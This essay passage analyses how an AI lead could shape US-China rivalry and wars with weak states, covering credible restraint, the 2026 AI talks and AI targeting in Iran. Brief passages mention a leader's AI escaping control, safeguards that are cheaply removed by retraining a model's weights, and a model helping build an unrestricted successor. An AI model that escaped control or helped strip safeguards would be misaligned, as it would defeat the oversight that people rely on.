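Espionage suits a state that wants to close the gap with the leader before competing openly, a strategy Layne called prebalancing. Mueller thinks China may choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies make the expensive discoveries and then putting them to better use. It would then have more reason to steal American research than to bomb the laboratories producing it. IAPS expects American projects to be too poorly protected to stop China from tracking their technical progress. CNAS recommends that the United States likewise prepare to reverse-engineer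 or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

Espionage might reduce the danger of war by helping the follower catch up, or by showing that the leader is not as far ahead as its companies claim. It could also increase the danger by revealing that a breakthrough is close.

### When states would accept the leader

A weak state without nuclear weapons would usually accommodate an AI leader, as most weak states have accommodated the United States. Such a state could not stop the leader, and it might want access to the leader's AI. It would probably resist only if the leader wanted to remove its government or protected its local enemies.

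China and Russia are more likely to accommodate an AI leader if they are confident that their nuclear weapons will keep working. They are also more likely to do so if they expect to share in the growth that AI brings, by buying the technology or copying it soon afterwards. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that states which lose the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later. A government that believes this has less reason to take desperate risks now.

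These conditions seemed to hold fairly well in 2026. Chinese models were only a few months behind, and according to most of the reports Mazarr cites, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a strategic defeat soon. He thinks this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

The leader's rise may be most dangerous if it takes several months or a few years, because that would be fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to plan an attack. If the lead grew over decades, rivals would have time to copy the technology and protect their nuclear weapons. If it grew in a few weeks, they might have no time to organise resistance and would have to accept the result, assuming the leader could also overcome their nuclear deterrents.

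A rival might also be content with the leader's power but fear that its AI would escape control. Generous terms on trade or territory would not remove that fear. The leader would have to convince the rival that its systems were safe, which might require revealing more about them than it wanted a competitor to know.

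## Whether a dominant AI power could promise restraint and be believed

A rival of a future AI superpower has to guess how that state will behave once nobody can stop it. Both theories of unipolarity face this problem. In Monteiro's theory, weak states arm because the unipole's current good intentions do not bind its future behavior. In Wohlforth's, peace among strong states depends on a policy that the next president can reverse. If the superpower could make a believable promise not to abuse its lead, its rivals would have less reason to attack it while they still could.

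### Institutions, accommodation and doubt

Ikenberry argues that the United States made its power acceptable by binding itself to institutions. After 1945 it built alliances and trade bodies whose rules it also had to follow. Smaller members gained a say in American policy, and suddenly changing course would have hurt the United States.

In *America Unrivaled*, Ikenberry asks whether this restraint is rooted in the American political system or is a "day-to-day matter" that officials control. His introduction notes that in its first months, the George W. Bush administration could walk away from the Kyoto Protocol, the International Criminal Court and two arms agreements and suffer fewer consequences than its partners. If the strongest member can leave an institution with few consequences, the institution restrains it only while it wants to stay. Still, in the 1990s many European and Asian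 governments worried more that the United States would drift away than that it would dominate them.

Waltz doubted that restraint reassures anyone for long. Ikenberry summarises him as arguing that a sole great power is fundamentally unrestrained, so its foreign policy becomes less disciplined and more dangerous to others.

Monteiro proposes "defensive accommodation", a strategy in which the unipole keeps the military status quo and makes room for rising economies. Rivals can check whether it is making room for them by looking at its tariffs and export controls, which is easier than judging its intentions. But Beckley objects, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, that this strategy would satisfy only a rival content with the status quo. China wants to change Taiwan's status and loosen the ring of American alliances along its coast. The "defensive" posture also relies on a large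 American force close to China.

### Why a promise loses its value

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could commit itself not to use a decisive strategic advantage from AI to "trample" other countries, that is, to threaten their survival. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but think that fear of it could be enough to start a preventive war. They argue for restraint on the basis of American self-interest, since such a war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

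They describe two difficulties. The "power shift" problem is that penalties that look large today may look small beside what the leader could gain later. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion abroad and agreed to lose it if it broke its word. That is about 3 percent of its annual output now, but it would be only 0.03 percent if AI made the economy a hundred times larger.

The "type shift" problem is that governments and their aims change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may want different things once dominance is within reach. Officials' past behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do, because none of them has held that much power.

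A simple model in the paper's appendix shows how hard it is to make a credible promise of restraint. The leader is either restrained, and gains nothing from domination, or aggressive, and gains *V*. Breaking the promise carries a penalty of *m*, so an aggressive leader will keep its word only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 10, an aggressive leader gains a net 90 by breaking the promise. It will therefore promise restraint, wait until it is strong enough, and then attack. A restrained leader would make the same promise, so the rival can't tell from the promise which type of leader it faces.

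### Four signals and a stronger guarantee

International relations scholars distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the sender pays and whether its later behaviour matters:

| Signal | When the leader pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Research to make AI models follow rules that protect sovereignty |
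| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips placed in a country that could seize them |

Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs would be poor signals of restraint. An aggressive leader would willingly pay for the same research as a restrained one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, including the chance to dominate.

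Tying hands works only if someone punishes the leading state for breaking its word. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a dominant AI power might not need their cooperation.

Congress could add a domestic check by demanding a larger role in decisions to use force, though the wording of the law would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. The raid that captured Maduro took hours. A first strike with AI-enabled weapons might also end within a week and involve no soldiers at all, so that definition might not cover it.

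Reducible costs look more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive leader might try to recapture them, but would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The arrangement would also expose the chips to attack by other enemies, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed.

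A "foreclosure guarantee" removes the dominant power's option to attack. For example, American AI models could refuse to help design weapons for disarming another state, even if the government ordered them to. A rival that was certain the models would refuse would not need to trust the government.

The rival would find it very hard to become certain, though. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret models. Even a model that kept to its limits could make scientific discoveries that people later turned into weapons, or help build a successor without those limits. A guarantee that carried over to every later model would create a different danger, because nobody could correct a mistake in it.

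Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such a weapon would have to detect who started the war, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A location limit is simpler, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. But that missile could not retaliate against the rival either, so a state that relied on it for deterrence would give up a great deal by accepting the limit.

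### How sure the rival is

Patell and Guest conclude that it is very hard to make a promise of restraint believable if the rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. It is much easier if the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to dominate others.

Suppose a rival would lose 1 unit in a war now and 10 units if the leader later gained dominance and abused it. The rival should attack only if it thinks the chance of that abuse is above 10 percent. If the leader is certain to gain dominance, it has to persuade the rival that the chance of abuse is below 10 percent. Now suppose the rival sees an even chance that dominance is possible and, if it is, an even chance that the leader gets it. The leader then only has to persuade the rival that the chance of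 abuse, if it does gain dominance, is below 40 percent, which several weak measures together might achieve.

The promise may not have to last forever either. If the rival expects to catch up in a few years, it needs protection only until then. China could take much longer to catch up in computing capacity than in AI models.

Reassurance can also backfire. If the Pentagon rewrote its secrecy rules to give Congress more oversight of AI-derived weapons, other governments might conclude that the Pentagon expected to have such weapons soon.

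### Relying less on trust

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States protect itself by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster for the United States however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

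Mazarr proposes a mixture of promises and protection that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, they would disperse and harden their AI facilities, and protect power grids, computer networks and other essential systems. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to work alone.

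His pledge covers a different danger from Patell and Guest's. A country could leave its rival's data centres alone throughout the race and still dominate the rival afterwards. Mazarr worries less about this because he expects AI advantages to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither side gets a sudden chance to impose its will.

Resilience works even if the other side is lying, but American resilience mainly protects Americans. If the United States hardened its data centres while pulling further ahead, China would lose some of its ability to slow the United States down and gain no safety in return. Resilience would reassure both countries only if China were about as well protected as the United States.

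### What Washington and Beijing have promised

American policy documents on AI emphasise winning. An executive order of January 2025 committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan that July opened with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the White House's paper on AI and growth used similar language in January 2026. These documents are mostly about regulation, infrastructure and exports, so "dominance" in them means industrial leadership rather than conquest. But Chinese officials have little reason to find the word reassuring, and the documents contain no promise about how the United States would use its lead.

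Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) both report the agreement, and the two governments' texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The agreement sets up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November.

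The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls the technology AI. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody defined what counts as an incident or what each side would have to report. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

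Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese account (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

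Even if both countries kept this promise, it would not address the fear of domination. It might prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but a president could still order an attack that AI had made possible. By Patell and Guest's standards, the talks are mostly "cheap talk", meaning statements a government can make without giving anything up. They think such diplomacy is still useful because it gives governments a place to negotiate stronger commitments and find out whether the other side believes them.

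But on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the curbs to test the truce. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That may be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Monteiro's strategy.

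### Reassuring Russia and China after 1991

The United States has tried to reassure weaker rivals before. In 1990, American and West German officials told Soviet leaders that NATO would not move eastward. People still dispute how much territory this assurance covered, and no treaty included it. In 1997, NATO and Russia signed a Founding Act in which NATO said it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons on new members' territory. Russia got a joint council where it could raise objections, but no veto.

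Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004, including the three Baltic states. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The assurances of 1990, the Founding Act and the withdrawal from the missile treaty came under three different presidents, so this looks a lot like the type shift problem.

The new members wanted protection from Russia, and Russia broke promises too. In 1994 it pledged, with the United States and Britain, to respect Ukraine's borders, and in 2014 it seized Crimea. So it is hard to know whether firmer American commitments would have kept relations friendly. Still, the experience suggests a limit to Ikenberry's argument. NATO reassured Germany, which was a member with a vote, but the same institution increasingly alarmed Russia, which was outside, as the alliance grew.

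American policy towards China was closer to Monteiro's accommodation. Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. For well over a decade Washington let China grow rich through trade, and China did not openly compete for global leadership, though it kept arming. Then the United States imposed broad tariffs in 2018 and restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022. Accommodation seems to have helped delay a rivalry, but it didn't commit the United States to keep accommodating China once China had grown rich.

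### American credibility after the wars of 2026

A reputation for restraint makes later promises easier to believe, and the attacks on Venezuela and Iran probably damaged America's. The second war with Iran began during negotiations, so other weak states have reason to doubt that talking to Washington will protect them. The Trump administration also maintained that its 2025 strikes on Iran did not need congressional approval, so a promise that relied on Congress to enforce it would be less convincing now. Patell and Guest note that the government partly justified those strikes as defending another nation, and that a future government could justify trampling a rival in the same way.

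The effect on China is harder to judge. Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue months after both attacks, so the attacks did not persuade it that talking was useless. But the dialogue requires little trust. China also has a nuclear arsenal, which Venezuela and Iran lacked, and its leaders could reasonably conclude that the arsenal protects them better than an American promise would. An American AI lead that threatened the arsenal would make such a promise much harder to believe.

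## How AI would change wars between the superpower and weak states

If China doubts an American promise of restraint, it can rely on its nuclear weapons for protection. Most weak states have no such protection, and Monteiro expects a sole superpower to fight wars against them. In 2011 Monteiro wrote that his theory is "robust to changes in military technology", except for changes large enough to end unipolarity. AI could therefore make these wars more or less common without undermining his explanation of why they happen. It could do so by changing what the superpower stands to lose by attacking, what each side knows, and how a weak state can retaliate.

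### The price of an attack

In the two-period example of preventive war, the unipole has a 0.9 chance of winning now but only 0.5 after the weak state has armed. Whether it attacks depends on how much each side would lose in a war:

| Unipole's loss | Weak state's loss | Unipole's gain from attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 1.75 | Waits |
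| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.70 | 1.60 | Attacks |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.70 | 1.75 | Waits |

If uncrewed weapons and precise intelligence cut both sides' losses from 0.25 to 0.1, the unipole attacks instead of waiting, even though the dispute is unchanged. If only the unipole's losses fall, it still waits, because a weak state that would suffer badly in a later war will settle for less. So weapons that also spare the enemy's people could do more to encourage preventive war than weapons that only protect the attacker's soldiers. This assumes that the weak state's government cares about its people's losses, and some dictators don't.

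AI would also change the odds of winning. Suppose it raised the unipole's chance of winning now to 0.98, with losses of 0.1. Attacking would yield 1.86. If the weak state's arming would still cut the unipole's later chance to 0.5, waiting would yield only 1.6, and the unipole would attack. But if the unipole's lead were large enough to keep its later chance at 0.85, waiting could yield 1.95, more than attacking. A superpower with a large AI lead might therefore worry less about a weak state's tanks and aircraft, but it would still have reason to attack a nuclear programme.

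Voters do not share these national losses equally. Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* that democracies fight more readily when they can substitute machines for soldiers. In an interview with Holland (2014), *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?*, he said that war then becomes "an exercise in check-writing rather than social mobilization".

Caverley's argument depends on who pays the taxes. Suppose a war would bring each citizen benefits worth $100 but cost an average of $150 in tax. The country as a whole would lose, but if people pay tax in proportion to their income, and the median voter earns 60 percent of the average income, that voter pays $90 and comes out $10 ahead. Conscription would spread the burden more evenly, giving the same voter more reason to object. Caverley calls this moral hazard, because voters take more risks when someone else bears part of the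 cost. A scholars' roundtable on his work, published by the online security studies forum ISSF, notes that the effect should grow with inequality.

Some evidence suggests that Americans did not feel much of the burden of recent wars. In a 2011 poll that Caverley cites, half of respondents thought the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had made very little difference to their lives. He also reports that democracies' share of new military interventions abroad rose from less than 15 percent between 1960 and 1989 to 43 percent in the 2000s. But the number of democracies also grew, which weakens this increase as evidence that they became more aggressive.

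AI would let the superpower replace even more soldiers with machines, since one person could direct many drones and software could do much of the analysts' work. If AI also made incomes more unequal, Caverley's theory would predict still more support for war. The theory applies less well to an authoritarian state that leads in AI, because its ruler may not need voters' consent.

### AI in Venezuela and Iran

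Little is public about the use of AI in the capture of Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model through the data company Palantir, but Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Even if the report is right, it does not establish that AI made the raid possible or reduced casualties.

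The use of AI against Iran is much better documented. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the Pentagon. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can suggest targets, the units best placed to strike them, and the weapons to use. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Palantir and Anthropic added Claude to the system in late 2024.

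Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said publicly in March that AI tools had cut work that used to take hours or days down to seconds. He also said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

AI helped American forces strike about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. On 11 March, when the total was about 5,500, President Trump reportedly thought there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces struck about 7,500 more over the next four weeks.

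Cooper later told the Senate that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days and destroyed 90 percent of Iran's defence industry, according to the War Department's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran*. He was responsible for the campaign, so he had an interest in a favourable assessment. Even if the damage was as great as he claimed, it may not have settled the dispute. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz.

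Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. AI can help an army find missile launchers, but destroying more of them does not necessarily make a government accept the attacker's terms.

The war also complicates the idea that leaders suffer little political damage from using force when casualties are low. By mid-March, at least seven of the roughly 50,000 American soldiers in the region had died. Yet Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in the November elections. Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that oil prices had been a sensitive issue for Trump since the summer.

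In Caverley's theory, the median voter supports a war because richer taxpayers bear more of the cost. But everyone who drives pays more when oil is expensive, and poorer households usually spend a larger share of their income on fuel. By closing the Strait of Hormuz, Iran imposed costs on the voters whom a capital-intensive military is supposed to shield from the costs of war. Few other weak states have a shipping route they can use this way.

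AI did not prevent serious targeting errors either. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, and more than 170 people died, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that outdated intelligence maps did not show the building was a school, and that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Other officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. AI's role remains unclear, but people have less time to catch an existing mistake when a system produces targets faster.

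One company's limits on its AI models are a weak guarantee for a country that fears attack, even though models might refuse to help a government dominate others, as the previous section suggested. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government then barred the company from military work and turned to others, including OpenAI.

### Whether better information would help

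Some wars start because one side misjudges the other. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that AGI could reduce this danger by simulating how a rival would interpret a move and how a crisis might escalate. Governments could run their own simulations under shared protocols without revealing everything about their systems. She writes mainly about rivalry between powerful states, but weak states misjudge the unipole too. Saddam Hussein might not have invaded Kuwait if he had expected an American-led army to drive him out.

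Her argument applies best to Monteiro's second path to war, in which a weak state makes a small gain to test what the unipole will tolerate. It applies less well to preventive war, because better forecasts would not remove the cause of the fighting. In the two-period example, both sides know each other's strength and the odds of winning, but they still fight because the weak state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

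Intentions are also hard to forecast when leaders have not yet formed them. The American government was undecided when Iraq invaded Kuwait, so even an excellent model of its thinking in July 1990 might have misled Saddam. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that AGI will not be able to predict reliably whether a particular war will occur, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe.

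Leaders may also ignore a good forecast. One of Kreps's examples is using AGI to trace the domestic consequences of a blockade. American officials did not need AGI to know that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, because Iran had threatened to do so for decades.

A weak state would also have reason to doubt AI predictions of what the superpower would do, because it would have to either trust a system its adversary controlled or build its own, which might be less accurate. Kreps accepts that governments could rely on AI too heavily and that shared systems could spread the same mistake to everyone.

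AI could help detect secret weapons programmes by searching satellite images, shipping records and equipment purchases for signs that people would miss. Debs and Monteiro found that a state usually won't start to arm if it expects to be caught and attacked, so better detection could prevent both the programme and the war.

An AI system that is usually right about which states are secretly arming can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one weak state in twenty is secretly arming, and the system detects 95 percent of those states but also flags 5 percent of the innocent ones. Half of the states it flags would then be innocent. A cautious unipole would ask for inspections, while one that expected an easy war might attack on evidence this weak, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

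Detection may also become harder as weapons change. After two wars with Iran, inspectors still did not know exactly where its newest enrichment plant was, even though such a plant needs buildings and unusual equipment. A cyberweapon on a foreign computer could be harder to find, because a government can copy software without leaving much for a satellite to see.

### New ways to hit back

Fearon expects AGI to spread destructive abilities to individuals and small groups, some with unclear ties to governments. He is especially worried about biological and chemical weapons, and about campaigns that make people distrust their government and one another. A weak state's rulers might see these abilities as a substitute for the nuclear weapons they cannot get.

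In the two-period example, the unipole held back when a sponsor's possible involvement raised its expected losses. A credible threat of retaliation by the weak state itself could have the same effect.

Making the threat credible would be difficult, though. To deter an attack, a government has to convince its enemy that it has the weapon and would use it, but announcing a biological weapon would give the unipole a strong reason to attack. The disease could also spread to the country that released it, which is one reason Fearon worries somewhat less about states using such weapons than about individuals and small groups. An attack by a group with unclear ties to a weak state could provoke the unipole into a war the state's rulers did not want, as al-Qaeda's attacks did in 2001.

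Influence campaigns would carry less risk, and they could target public support for a war. Fearon doubts that AI could persuade large majorities to adopt one view, and thinks it would mostly deepen scepticism and division. That might make it harder for a democracy to keep fighting, but a government that already distrusts its domestic critics might blame foreign influence and carry on.

Weak states may gain more from better conventional defences. Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors and drones can find them. Drones have already helped Ukraine resist a much larger army, but they do not always favour the defender. They also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

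This would make a weak country harder to invade, but it would offer less protection against the kind of force the United States used in 2026. Bombing Iran did not require an army to cross Iranian territory, and the forces that captured Maduro did not have to hold ground. If invasion became more difficult while raids and bombing became easier, a unipole might fight fewer long wars and attack weak states more often.

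Cyberattacks could make every military more hesitant. Fearon points out that commanders who cannot tell whether an enemy has got into their systems will have less confidence in any complex operation. He calls this a possible mild force for peace if both sides are about equally vulnerable. But a superpower with far better AI might be able to secure its own systems and disable a weak state's communications, which would make attacking that state easier.

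### Submission without a war

A large enough lead might make resistance so plainly hopeless that weak states give in without fighting. This extends Wohlforth's argument about major powers to minor ones. It has some force because most weak states already accommodate the United States. But Saddam in 2003 and Maduro in 2026 faced a far stronger enemy and still refused its demands. A ruler who expects to lose power either way has little reason to give in, even if his chance of winning is small.

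A unipole could make smaller demands and enforce them without an invasion. It might threaten to shut down a country's electricity grid, freeze its money abroad, or cut off the AI services that its hospitals, banks and ministries depend on. A government could back down over a trade agreement or a military base and remain in office, so a settlement would be easier to reach.

Such coercion might never appear in war statistics, because the usual data sets count battle deaths. The two states would be at peace only in the sense that their armies were not fighting. People can still die when the power fails or medicine runs out, and their government may have had no real choice but to comply.

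Threatening to cut off a weak state's electricity or computing might also lead to war. The United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941 to press it to give up its conquests in Asia, and Japan went to war. A weak state that expected a cutoff might likewise attack while it still could.

### Controlling a country after victory

Wohlforth estimates that nearly all the casualties and costs of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq came from the insurgencies that followed the overthrow of their governments. A technology that reduced the casualties and costs of invasion but not of occupation would leave most of the total unchanged.

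Earlier military machines have a discouraging record against insurgents. According to Caverley, democracies won 62 percent of large wars between states but only 47 percent of campaigns against insurgents, though the case counts he plots put the second figure at about 55 percent. He also cites research by the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, who found that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents. These armies cause more accidental damage, learn less from local people, and have more trouble protecting them.

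AI could make up for some of this. It can translate conversations, match faces and follow thousands of vehicles at once, and robots might eventually patrol streets without putting soldiers at risk. An old rule of thumb calls for 20 counterinsurgents for every 1,000 inhabitants, which would mean 1.8 million for Iran's population of about 90 million. Caverley notes that later research has cast doubt on the exact ratio but found that more troops improve the chance of success. Democracies are unlikely to send that many soldiers, but a superpower with a huge AI-driven economy might be able to build enough robots instead.

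Machines might not be able to replace soldiers in an occupation. Local people often give information to those they trust to protect them, and they might find it hard to trust a robot patrol. An occupier could instead rely on constant surveillance and punishment, which would require less cooperation. This might suppress a rebellion, but the occupier would then rule the country directly, and Monteiro's theory, which is about independent states, would no longer apply to their relationship.

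The available evidence about AI in counterinsurgency is discouraging. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of AI targeting against the Islamist group al-Shabaab in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Maven project began. But the evidence does not support the hope that better targeting would solve the problem of accidental damage.

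A superpower might use such methods even if they worked badly. Caverley (2009) argues in *The Myth of Military Myopia* that American voters supported heavy firepower in Vietnam because it lightened their own burden enough to outweigh the lower chance of winning. If AI lightened that burden further, voters might tolerate an unsuccessful campaign for longer.

Washington could also avoid occupation, as it did in Venezuela by leaving most of the government in place and pressing Maduro's successor to cooperate. AI could help it monitor whether such a government was keeping its commitments. But this approach requires a leader who is able to govern the country and willing to cooperate. In Iran, the joint American and Israeli attack killed the supreme leader, and his son took over and kept fighting.
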